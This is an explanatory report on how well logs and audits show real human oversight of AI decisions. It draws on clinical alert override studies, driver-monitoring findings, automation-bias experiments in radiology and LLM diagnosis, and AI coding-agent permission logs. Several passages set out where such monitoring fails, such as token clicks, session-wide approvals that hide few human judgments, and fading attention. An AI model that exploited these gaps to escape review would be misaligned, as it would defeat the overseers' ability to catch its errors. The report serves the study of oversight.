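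| | Doctor overrode it | Doctor followed it | Response unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |
| Right alerts (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |

The software was wrong in 354 of the 382 cases in this sample (92.7%). Doctors overrode it in 340 of those 354 cases, a hit rate of 96%, and in 15 of the 28 cases where it was right, a false alarm rate of 54%. Together, these 355 overrides give the 92.9% override rate that Park and colleagues report.

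Of the doctors' 355 overrides, 340 were appropriate, although the override rate alone might suggest that they were recklessly ignoring safety warnings. But they also overrode more than half of the warnings that were right, and their high hit rate isn't strong evidence of careful judgment. When nearly every alert is wrong, a doctor who overrides all of them without reading has a hit rate of 100%. That doctor would have made 28 mistakes in this sample, while the real doctors made at least 23. Overrides, like confirmations, can be made with only a token review, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alerts can make overriding habitual.

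These percentages do not describe the hospital as a whole, because Park and colleagues chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, and sampled overridden and apparently accepted alerts in roughly equal numbers. Expert judgments can also be an uncertain standard, and the panel members disagreed fairly often before they discussed the cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the doctors' responses.

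The study also found that the log understated the override rate. According to the log, doctors accepted 182 of the 382 alerts and overrode the other 200. But patients' records showed that many doctors had removed the prescription and then ordered the same drug again within 48 hours, which Park and colleagues counted as an override. They found 355 overrides in total (93%), so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides. An earlier study at the same hospital, using only log data, had put the rate at 61.9%. The missed re-orders explain part of the difference, though the choice of alerts and a change in the software's drug database may also have contributed. The bank could make a similar mistake if it counted an override that a senior colleague reversed an hour later.

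### How long was the reviewer reading?

Review times raise two separate questions: whether the log recorded them accurately, and what the person was doing during them. Hospital record systems have been useful for studying these questions because they log staff activity in detail. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* describes time-and-motion studies, in which observers watch people work and note the times, as the gold standard for checking such logs.

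*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared observed times with log-derived times for events such as check-in and logging on and off during 101 patient visits. The average differences were small, but individual visits varied much more. For physician log-off, the standard deviation was about six times the average difference. Log-derived times may therefore be good enough for comparing averages over many visits but less reliable for a single visit. The comparison tested only the timing of events, not whether a physician who was logged on was reading.

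To estimate reading time, an analyst has to decide when a person counts as active. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022), a research review, found 58 articles that measured active use of patient records. Only 34 explained their definition of active use or cited an article that did. Some used a measure with a five-second inactivity threshold from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software.

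A short threshold can penalise careful readers. Suppose the bank's software counted at most five seconds of review time after each click or scroll. A reviewer who studied a set of payslips for 90 seconds, scrolling every 15 seconds, would get credit for 30 seconds. A colleague who scrolled up and down for 90 seconds while talking on the phone would get credit for all 90.

Counting all the time that a file is open overstates review time. A file left on the screen over lunch appears to have had a long, careful review, and five files open side by side for ten minutes add up to 50 minutes of apparent review. The auditor can correct for this by counting overlapping time once and comparing the total with the length of the shift, but neither correction shows which of the five files the reviewer was looking at.

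Batch approval, which a former Cigna doctor described, can make a review look faster or slower than it was. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 files in 100 minutes and then confirms all 20 within 40 seconds. If the software measures the time between clicks, it records 100 minutes for the first case and about two seconds for each of the others. The review looks careful judged by the mean time of five minutes, but token judged by the median of two seconds. The recorded times would be the same if the reviewer had spent the 100 minutes on other work and then clicked 20 times.

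Short times are more informative when the task has a minimum length. The average interview at the Polish employment service lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to ministry statistics from the service's electronic system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this left about 20 seconds per question, including the time to choose an answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. The researchers suggest that counsellors did not ask some of the questions directly, perhaps because they thought they already knew the answers. Interviews this short are good evidence of a superficial assessment, but they don't show how many people ended up in the wrong category.

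### Hands on the steering wheel

Driver-assistance systems raise a similar problem, because the car does much of the driving while a person is supposed to supervise it. One way to check the driver's attention is to measure torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined this method after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, involving Tesla's Autopilot. Its 2017 report listed as a safety issue the use of "surrogate means" to judge the driver's engagement.

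The agency returned to the subject after a 2018 crash involving a Tesla Model X. A driver can move the wheel without looking at the road, so the NTSB called steering-wheel torque "a poor surrogate measure of driver engagement with the driving task", as quoted in The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had dismissed eye tracking, a more direct measure, as "ineffective". The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes that monitoring a driver's interaction with the wheel is inadequate, and recommends that manufacturers develop an effective way to monitor engagement.

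A lack of steering input can be more revealing. Consumer Reports describes another crash in which Autopilot was on almost continuously for the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, and the driver did not touch the wheel for the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The NTSB found that coffee, a bagel and the radio had distracted him, so other evidence confirmed the inattention that the lack of steering input suggested.

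Clicks and scrolls at the bank have much the same weakness as torque. A reviewer can produce them without thinking about the application, particularly if the software requires one every few minutes to check that somebody is there.

### Reasons chosen from a menu

The research on drug alerts also illustrates how little a reason code can reveal. In the study of kidney warnings mentioned above, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), doctors and nurse practitioners justified 180 of 250 overrides by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past. After checking the patients' records, the researchers judged 58 of those 180 overrides (32%) appropriate, compared with 30% of all 250. The most common reason therefore gave an auditor almost no help in telling good overrides from bad ones. Prescribers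 who chose "other" added no explanation.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) found that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts, and that 37.7% had no documented reason for the override.

Other reasons for overriding an alert are promises to do something later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and doctors and other users overrode it 742 times. They most often said that they would repeat the measurement (283 times), review the patient's chart (188) or discuss the matter with the patient (179). These entries don't show that anyone kept the promise, but an auditor can check some of them. For example, if a doctor promised to measure the blood pressure again, the patient's record should contain a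 second reading.

The bank's auditor could test reason codes in the same way. Finding code 03, "insufficient income", on 200 refusals proves little, since all 200 applicants may have earned too little. The auditor would learn more by searching for cases where the code is false, such as refusals of applicants whose verified income was above the bank's threshold. Several such refusals under one reviewer's account would suggest that the reviewer was copying the tool's explanation or choosing the first item on the menu.

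### Differences between reviewers

An unusual override rate can be a good reason to inspect a reviewer's cases, even though override rates don't measure quality. Comparing reviewers' rates works best when the bank assigns applications at random, so that each reviewer faces about the same share of wrong recommendations. A large difference in override rates must then come from the reviewers' hit rates, their false alarm rates or both, and the auditor has to open the files to find out which.

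When cases are not randomly assigned to reviewers, differences in the cases may explain why some reviewers override more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process these drugs. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the alerts and rheumatologists 57%. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken this type of drug before, compared with about 4% for patients who had not. If rheumatologists see more patients who have taken these painkillers before, they could have a much higher override rate without being any less careful.

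Software design can also produce large differences. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings intercepted 54.2% and reminders intercepted 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the design may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a reviewer who sees reminders can't fairly be compared with one who sees mandatory alerts.

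Even a reviewer with a truly unusual override rate may be no worse than the others. Cho and colleagues compared 25 prescribers who overrode 95% of their kidney warnings with a group who overrode 78.9%. The share of overrides that were appropriate was similar, at 28.4% and 31.6% respectively. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined a sample of 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who most often overrode warnings about drug combinations, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate.

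A comparison limited to one drug may be more useful. For metformin, a diabetes drug, Cho and colleagues found that 21% of overrides by doctors in the high-override group were appropriate, compared with 54% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since this was one of several comparisons, but it would justify examining those doctors' metformin prescriptions first.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. If the true override rate is *r* and a reviewer handles *n* independent cases, the observed rate typically varies by about one standard error:

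standard error = √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

For an override rate of 5% and 1,000 cases a week, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so weekly rates between about 3.6% and 6.4% are unremarkable. With 100 cases, the standard error is 2.2 points, and even a rate of 9% could easily be due to chance. A reviewer whose true rate is 5% has about a 1 in 170 chance of making no overrides in 100 cases, so an auditor should expect to find about one reviewer with no overrides in a department of 170 such reviewers.

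### Trends and sudden changes

Overrides may fall gradually because the tool is improving or because the reviewers are becoming careless. If the model version and the mix of applicants have stayed the same, carelessness becomes more plausible, and the auditor should arrange for fresh decisions on a sample of recent confirmations as well as overrides.

A steady override rate can be misleading too. Suppose the economy changes and the tool's wrong recommendations rise from 50 to 100 in every 1,000. Reviewer A still overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, so the override rate stays at 5%. But A's hit rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the number of wrong decisions after review rises from 20 to 70. The bank therefore needs to check the tool's accuracy regularly, even when the reviewers' figures look stable.

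Sudden changes are often easier to investigate, because the log records the date. Suppose the override rate falls from 5% to 1% on the day the bank installs a new version of the tool. The new version might be much more accurate, or the update might have moved the override button to another screen. If the same fall happened without an update, the auditor might ask whether a manager had announced a new target. A change that affects every reviewer on the same day probably has a common cause like these, while a change in one reviewer's rate is more likely to involve that person's cases, workload or habits.

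The inspection should therefore cover the organisation and the software as well as the reviewer. *How Context Matters* (2025), a further study of the Polish algorithm, groups the influences on staff oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives examples of hospital alerts that people had good reason to dismiss. One alert appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record, a fault that retraining the clinician would not have fixed.

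If one reviewer is at fault, the bank has to deal with the decisions already made. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, tells organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again and overturning them, for example when there is a single "rogue" reviewer. The bank can use the log to list every application the reviewer handled and find the date when the pattern changed. A second reviewer can then decide those cases again without seeing the first decision, starting with the refusals, since those applicants may still be waiting for a loan they should have received.

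## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Experiments can measure what share of an AI's errors a reviewer catches, which logs cannot do. Researchers choose cases whose correct answers they know, make sure the AI is wrong in some of them, and count how often people notice. People usually catch some of the errors, but a wrong suggestion often makes them less accurate than they would have been alone. The size of this drop depends on the kind of error, the person's expertise and how the AI presents its answer.

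### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

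| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying them. An ordinary log would therefore have recorded a fair number of overrides in every group, including the one that rated only a fifth of the wrongly labelled images correctly.

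The table compares images that had correct AI suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated them unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers only simulated the AI.

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested a real commercial AI tool with ten readers from the UK's public breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases with the AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged, which together made up 47% of the set.

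With the AI, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers it had missed. Their median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% on the women it had wrongly flagged. The readers therefore flagged fewer women in both groups when they used the AI. They all did the round without the AI first, so some of this decrease could be a general change between the two rounds rather than an effect of the AI.

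The difference may be partly because readers can examine and dismiss a false flag but have nothing to examine when the tool misses a cancer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem that the aid did not flag. The bank's reviewer would risk an error of omission if the tool recommended a loan without accounting for the applicant's other debts.

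When both the AI and the reader missed a cancer, an ordinary log would have shown an experienced professional agreeing with the software, just as it would for a healthy patient. Reading times would not have helped much either. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases without AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Readers may simply have spent the extra nine seconds inspecting the marks.

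On the missed cancers, eye-tracking cameras recorded the readers' gaze settling on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference far too subtle to appear in a log of clicks. In another eye-tracking study, covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. The AI seemed to draw their attention towards suspicious areas, but reading took about 30 seconds either way.

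Experience appears to protect people better against false findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In apparently half of the scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times. Each group apparently had only three readers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

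Subtler mistakes are harder to notice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, which appears to summarize the same study, reports that readers followed the altered advice about a third of the time. A log would have recorded the altered recommendations in the same way as the unaltered ones.

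### Doctors advised by language models

Language models can also mislead doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

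The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages appear to include the three cases with sound advice, so scores probably fell further in the other three. The training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice, and because everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

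About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. A log of who opened the recommendations would therefore have looked much the same for both groups, although one was getting far worse advice.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the advice matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including errors it had made itself, in one of three forms: a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

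| Form of advice | AI's diagnosis wrong | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five (first choice) | 35% | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Some radiologists might have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the AI, so the third column doesn't measure persuasion alone.

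Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists repeated about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone.

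Part of the gain may have come from the AI, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but it had no significant benefit in the cases where the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format.

Radiologists overrode a much larger share of the wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but an auditor with only the log could easily have concluded from the override rates that both groups were equally vigilant. With the reasoning, radiologists overrode about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and 6% to 9% of the right ones, for an overall override rate of about 20%. With the list, they overrode 20% to 37% of the wrong diagnoses and more of the right ones, for an overall rate between 15% and 29%.

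### Explanations, confidence scores and delays

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. At the bank, "declared income is €400 higher than the payslip shows" would be a useful explanation if the payslip appeared next to it. A list of numerical weights for 60 variables would be much harder to check.

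The EDPS suggests showing people how confident the AI is. Taib and colleagues' experiment, in which the AI tool gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100, offers a small hint that this can help with false alarms. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three AI marks, scored from 10 to 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did so with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. This is only one image, and a score can't alert readers to a cancer that the AI did not mark.

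Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, but does not eliminate it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography professionals and students interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

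*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also compared first and final answers. Medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, and the researchers checked whether the AI's advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times.

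The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all the assessments, including those where the AI's advice was right, so 7% is not the share of the AI's errors that the experts accepted.

A log that kept only the final answers would have shown all 67 as agreement with the AI. If the bank required reviewers to record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, its log would show who changed their mind, but not whether the new decision was better.

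Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion may make people harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions considerably improved physicians' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. The best order therefore depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong.

There is less evidence on forced delays. Spitzer and colleagues made every participant spend at least ten seconds on each case, and radiologists still repeated many wrong diagnoses. All the groups had the same minimum, so the experiment doesn't show whether the delay helped. A delay would make logged review times look better, because nobody could confirm a case in two seconds.

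### Lending and hiring decisions

The Joint Research Centre's experiment is the closest to the bank's situation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers under a time limit and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well.

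Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that considered both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

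The researchers did not deliberately include a fixed share of wrong recommendations. In their checks, the generic models misclassified 8% to 9% of applicants and the fair ones about 15%, though the researchers caution that these checks may overstate the models' reliability.

The warning made no apparent difference to how often participants followed the AI, and they did not follow either kind of AI very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, and people with an AI earned no more than people without one.

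The AI still influenced their choices. Participants working alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. An ordinary log would have shown people overriding about 45% of even the clearest recommendations. These overrides did not bring the company better applicants or stop the generic AI from tilting decisions against women, though a manager reading the log might have taken them for independent judgment. The tilt would not have been visible in any single log entry.

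### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that people can catch AI errors comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that estimated the risk to the children on a scale from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

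The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had displayed incorrect scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Most of the incorrect scores were only slightly off. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

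The workers also heard the caller's account and could search hundreds of pieces of administrative data about the family. The bank's reviewer would have a similar advantage if the screen showed the payslips, but not if it showed only the tool's risk score.

At the time, an ordinary log would have recorded the displayed score, the worker's decision and any supervisor's approval, but not that workers were resisting the wrong scores in particular. De-Arteaga and colleagues could establish this only because the fault meant that each case had a second, corrected score. Records can therefore provide some evidence about error detection if they preserve enough of the inputs to recalculate the output later.

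The corrected score, however, is only what the model should have displayed, and it could still be wrong about a child. The county also did not expect workers to follow the score every time, because it covered only part of what they had to consider. And unlike in an experiment, nobody assigned the faulty scores at random.

### When the person and the AI do well together

Catching an AI's errors is different from working well with it, but the two are easy to confuse. Gaube and colleagues call the first "error detection". They use "synergy" for the more demanding goal of a person and an AI together outperforming either one alone.

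A large Swedish trial shows why a good result from radiologists and AI working together doesn't tell us whether the radiologists caught the AI's errors. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

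The AI had two jobs in the trial. It decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it also helped them find suspicious areas. The higher detection rate is the combined effect of the AI's own accuracy, this way of dividing up the work and the radiologists' judgment. Very different contributions by the radiologists could have produced it, as these invented figures for 200 cancers show:

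| | Radiologists who catch no missed cancers | Radiologists who catch nearly half |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | 170 | 140 |
| Flagged cancers that radiologists act on | 161 | 133 |
| Unflagged cancers that radiologists find | 0 of 30 | 28 of 60 |
| Cancers detected in total | 161 (80.5%) | 161 (80.5%) |

In the first column, the radiologists find none of the cancers that the AI missed, and they dismiss nine that it flagged. In the second, they find cancer in 28 women whose cancers the AI missed. To tell which column is closer to the truth, someone would have to count the cancers the AI flagged separately from those it missed.

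Patients benefit from the joint result of the AI and the radiologists, so none of this is a reason to avoid using the AI. It matters when a hospital presents that result as evidence that its radiologists oversee the AI effectively.

A poor joint result can mislead in the same way, because people may fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. To close that gap, the physicians mostly needed to recognise when the model was right, and catching more of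 its errors would have helped little.

Radiologists in Stockholm showed a similar reluctance in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that used AI as a third reader in routine screening of about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that they called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by a single radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a concern that they agreed with the AI too often when it flagged a case wrongly and too rarely when it was right. A log would have shown them rejecting more than 95% of the AI-only flags, which looks like vigilance, but the rejected cases could include missed cancers.

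*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, comes closer to explaining why people and an AI tool can do well together. Giving workers an algorithmic tool reduced both harm to children and racial disparities. Workers did not intervene more often for children with high risk scores, which is evidence that they were not following the tool mechanically. Their discussions also shifted towards topics that complemented the tool's data. This suggests that they contributed something the tool did not, although the experiment did not measure how many of the tool's errors they caught.

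### Time, workload, rarity and expertise

Expertise has the strongest support as a reason some reviewers catch more AI errors than others. More experienced people resisted wrong advice better in the 2023 mammography experiment, the aneurysm study and the radiography study. But expertise isn't enough on its own. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images, and the veteran NHS readers missed most of the cancers the AI had missed.

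The evidence on time pressure is more mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, harmful switches were about as common with time pressure as without it, at roughly 7%, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. This comparison is only descriptive, because the researchers had too few usable results for their planned statistical tests. Still, it suggests that rushing can make mistakes worse without making them more frequent, and a count of errors would miss that.

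None of these experiments isolated workload. With AI, the Swedish radiologists had fewer images to read and the screening detected more cancers, but this doesn't show that the lighter workload improved detection. A session of 20 or 60 cases also can't show how much worse a reviewer gets over a week of 1,000 applications.

The biggest difference between these experiments and ordinary work is probably how often there is something to catch. In most of the experiments, the AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% in the bank example. In the NHS readers' test set, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, while the rates reported in the Swedish trial imply about eight cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Researchers include many errors because they would otherwise need far more cases, but none of these experiments varied how common the errors were.

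The language model experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so doctors today may see errors less often than these participants did. Rare errors could well be harder to catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose the ability to step in when a system seldom needs them to.

Other differences could make laboratory results too pessimistic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four without it had experts do tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of the bias. But these studies are few and varied,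 and the NHS readers were also doing a familiar task.

Accountability may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A radiologist who misses a cancer in an experiment harms nobody, while a call worker in Allegheny County may have to explain a decision about a child. But people in an experiment know that someone is studying their answers, which could make them more careful than they would be in their normal work.

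The experiments are therefore much better evidence that experienced, well-trained people can miss AI errors than of how many a particular reviewer will miss. NHS readers detected 39% of the cancers their software had missed, but the bank can't assume its reviewer catches 39% of its tool's errors. It would have to measure the hit rate with its own tool, files and staff.

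## What do approval logs show when the system is an AI agent?

The bank's log records one human decision per application. An AI agent handling an application might open eight documents, query a credit register, run a calculation and write a letter. It could ask a person for permission before every step, once for the whole session, or not at all. Its log is much longer than the bank's, but it can contain fewer human judgments, and each may concern only a small part of the decision.

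### One "yes", many actions

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents caught on first. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, an organisation can have it log every permission decision, with a label for where the decision came from. If the bank's agent kept the same kind of log, part of it might look like this:

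| Time | Tool | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40:12 | Read | accept | user_temporary |
| 10:40:14 | Read | accept | config |
| 10:40:15 | Read | accept | config |
| 10:41:30 | Write | accept | user_temporary |

The label "user_temporary" means that a person approved either that one action or similar ones for the rest of the session. "Config" usually means that the software allowed the action without prompting the user. It could have done so because of a saved rule, a company policy, the current permission mode or an earlier session-wide approval, and the entry does not record which.

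A careful auditor would count two human approvals here, where a careless one would count four, and would suspect that the first approval also covered the next two reads. The log also omits file names and commands unless an administrator turns on extra detail, so the auditor could not tell whose payslips the agent had opened.

The number of human approvals in Claude Code's logs depends partly on how it is run. When a developer uses it interactively, an approval for the whole session is labeled as human only once. When another program runs it, every later action covered by that approval also gets the human label, so one click can look like a hundred approvals. Rejection counts can also mislead, because older versions recorded some technical failures as a person's refusal.

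The log is much better for reconstructing events. All the actions that follow from one instruction share an identifier, which Anthropic presents as a way to trace everything the agent did in response.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

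Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Those with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. One session can contain many turns, so these percentages of turns have a different denominator from the approval figures, which are percentages of sessions.

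Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. A more worrying interpretation is that long experience without trouble has made users inattentive, so they interrupt only when a problem is hard to miss.

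The rise in interruptions could also have happened without any change in vigilance. A new user who must approve each edit can stop a bad one by refusing it, which does not count as an interruption. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent mid-task.

Longer turns would have a similar effect. If new users' turns averaged 10 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 20, new users would interrupt 5 times per 1,000 actions and experienced users 4.5 times, even though the rate per turn had risen from 5% to 9%.

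Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings lead beginners towards approving each action. The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day.

People interrupt AI agents for many reasons, so an interruption rate, like an override rate, includes more than caught errors. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

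Interventions can also become less frequent while the agent's work improves. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

To tell whether supervision is becoming better targeted or less attentive, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong. They would also need to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and count refusals and interruptions together.

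| What to measure | If supervision is better targeted | If attention is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions that users stop | Rises or holds steady | Falls |
| Timing | Users step in before the damage | Users step in after it |
| Sound work that users interrupt | Little | Unchanged or more |
| What prompts an interruption | Often a subtle mistake | Mostly obvious trouble, such as a stuck agent |

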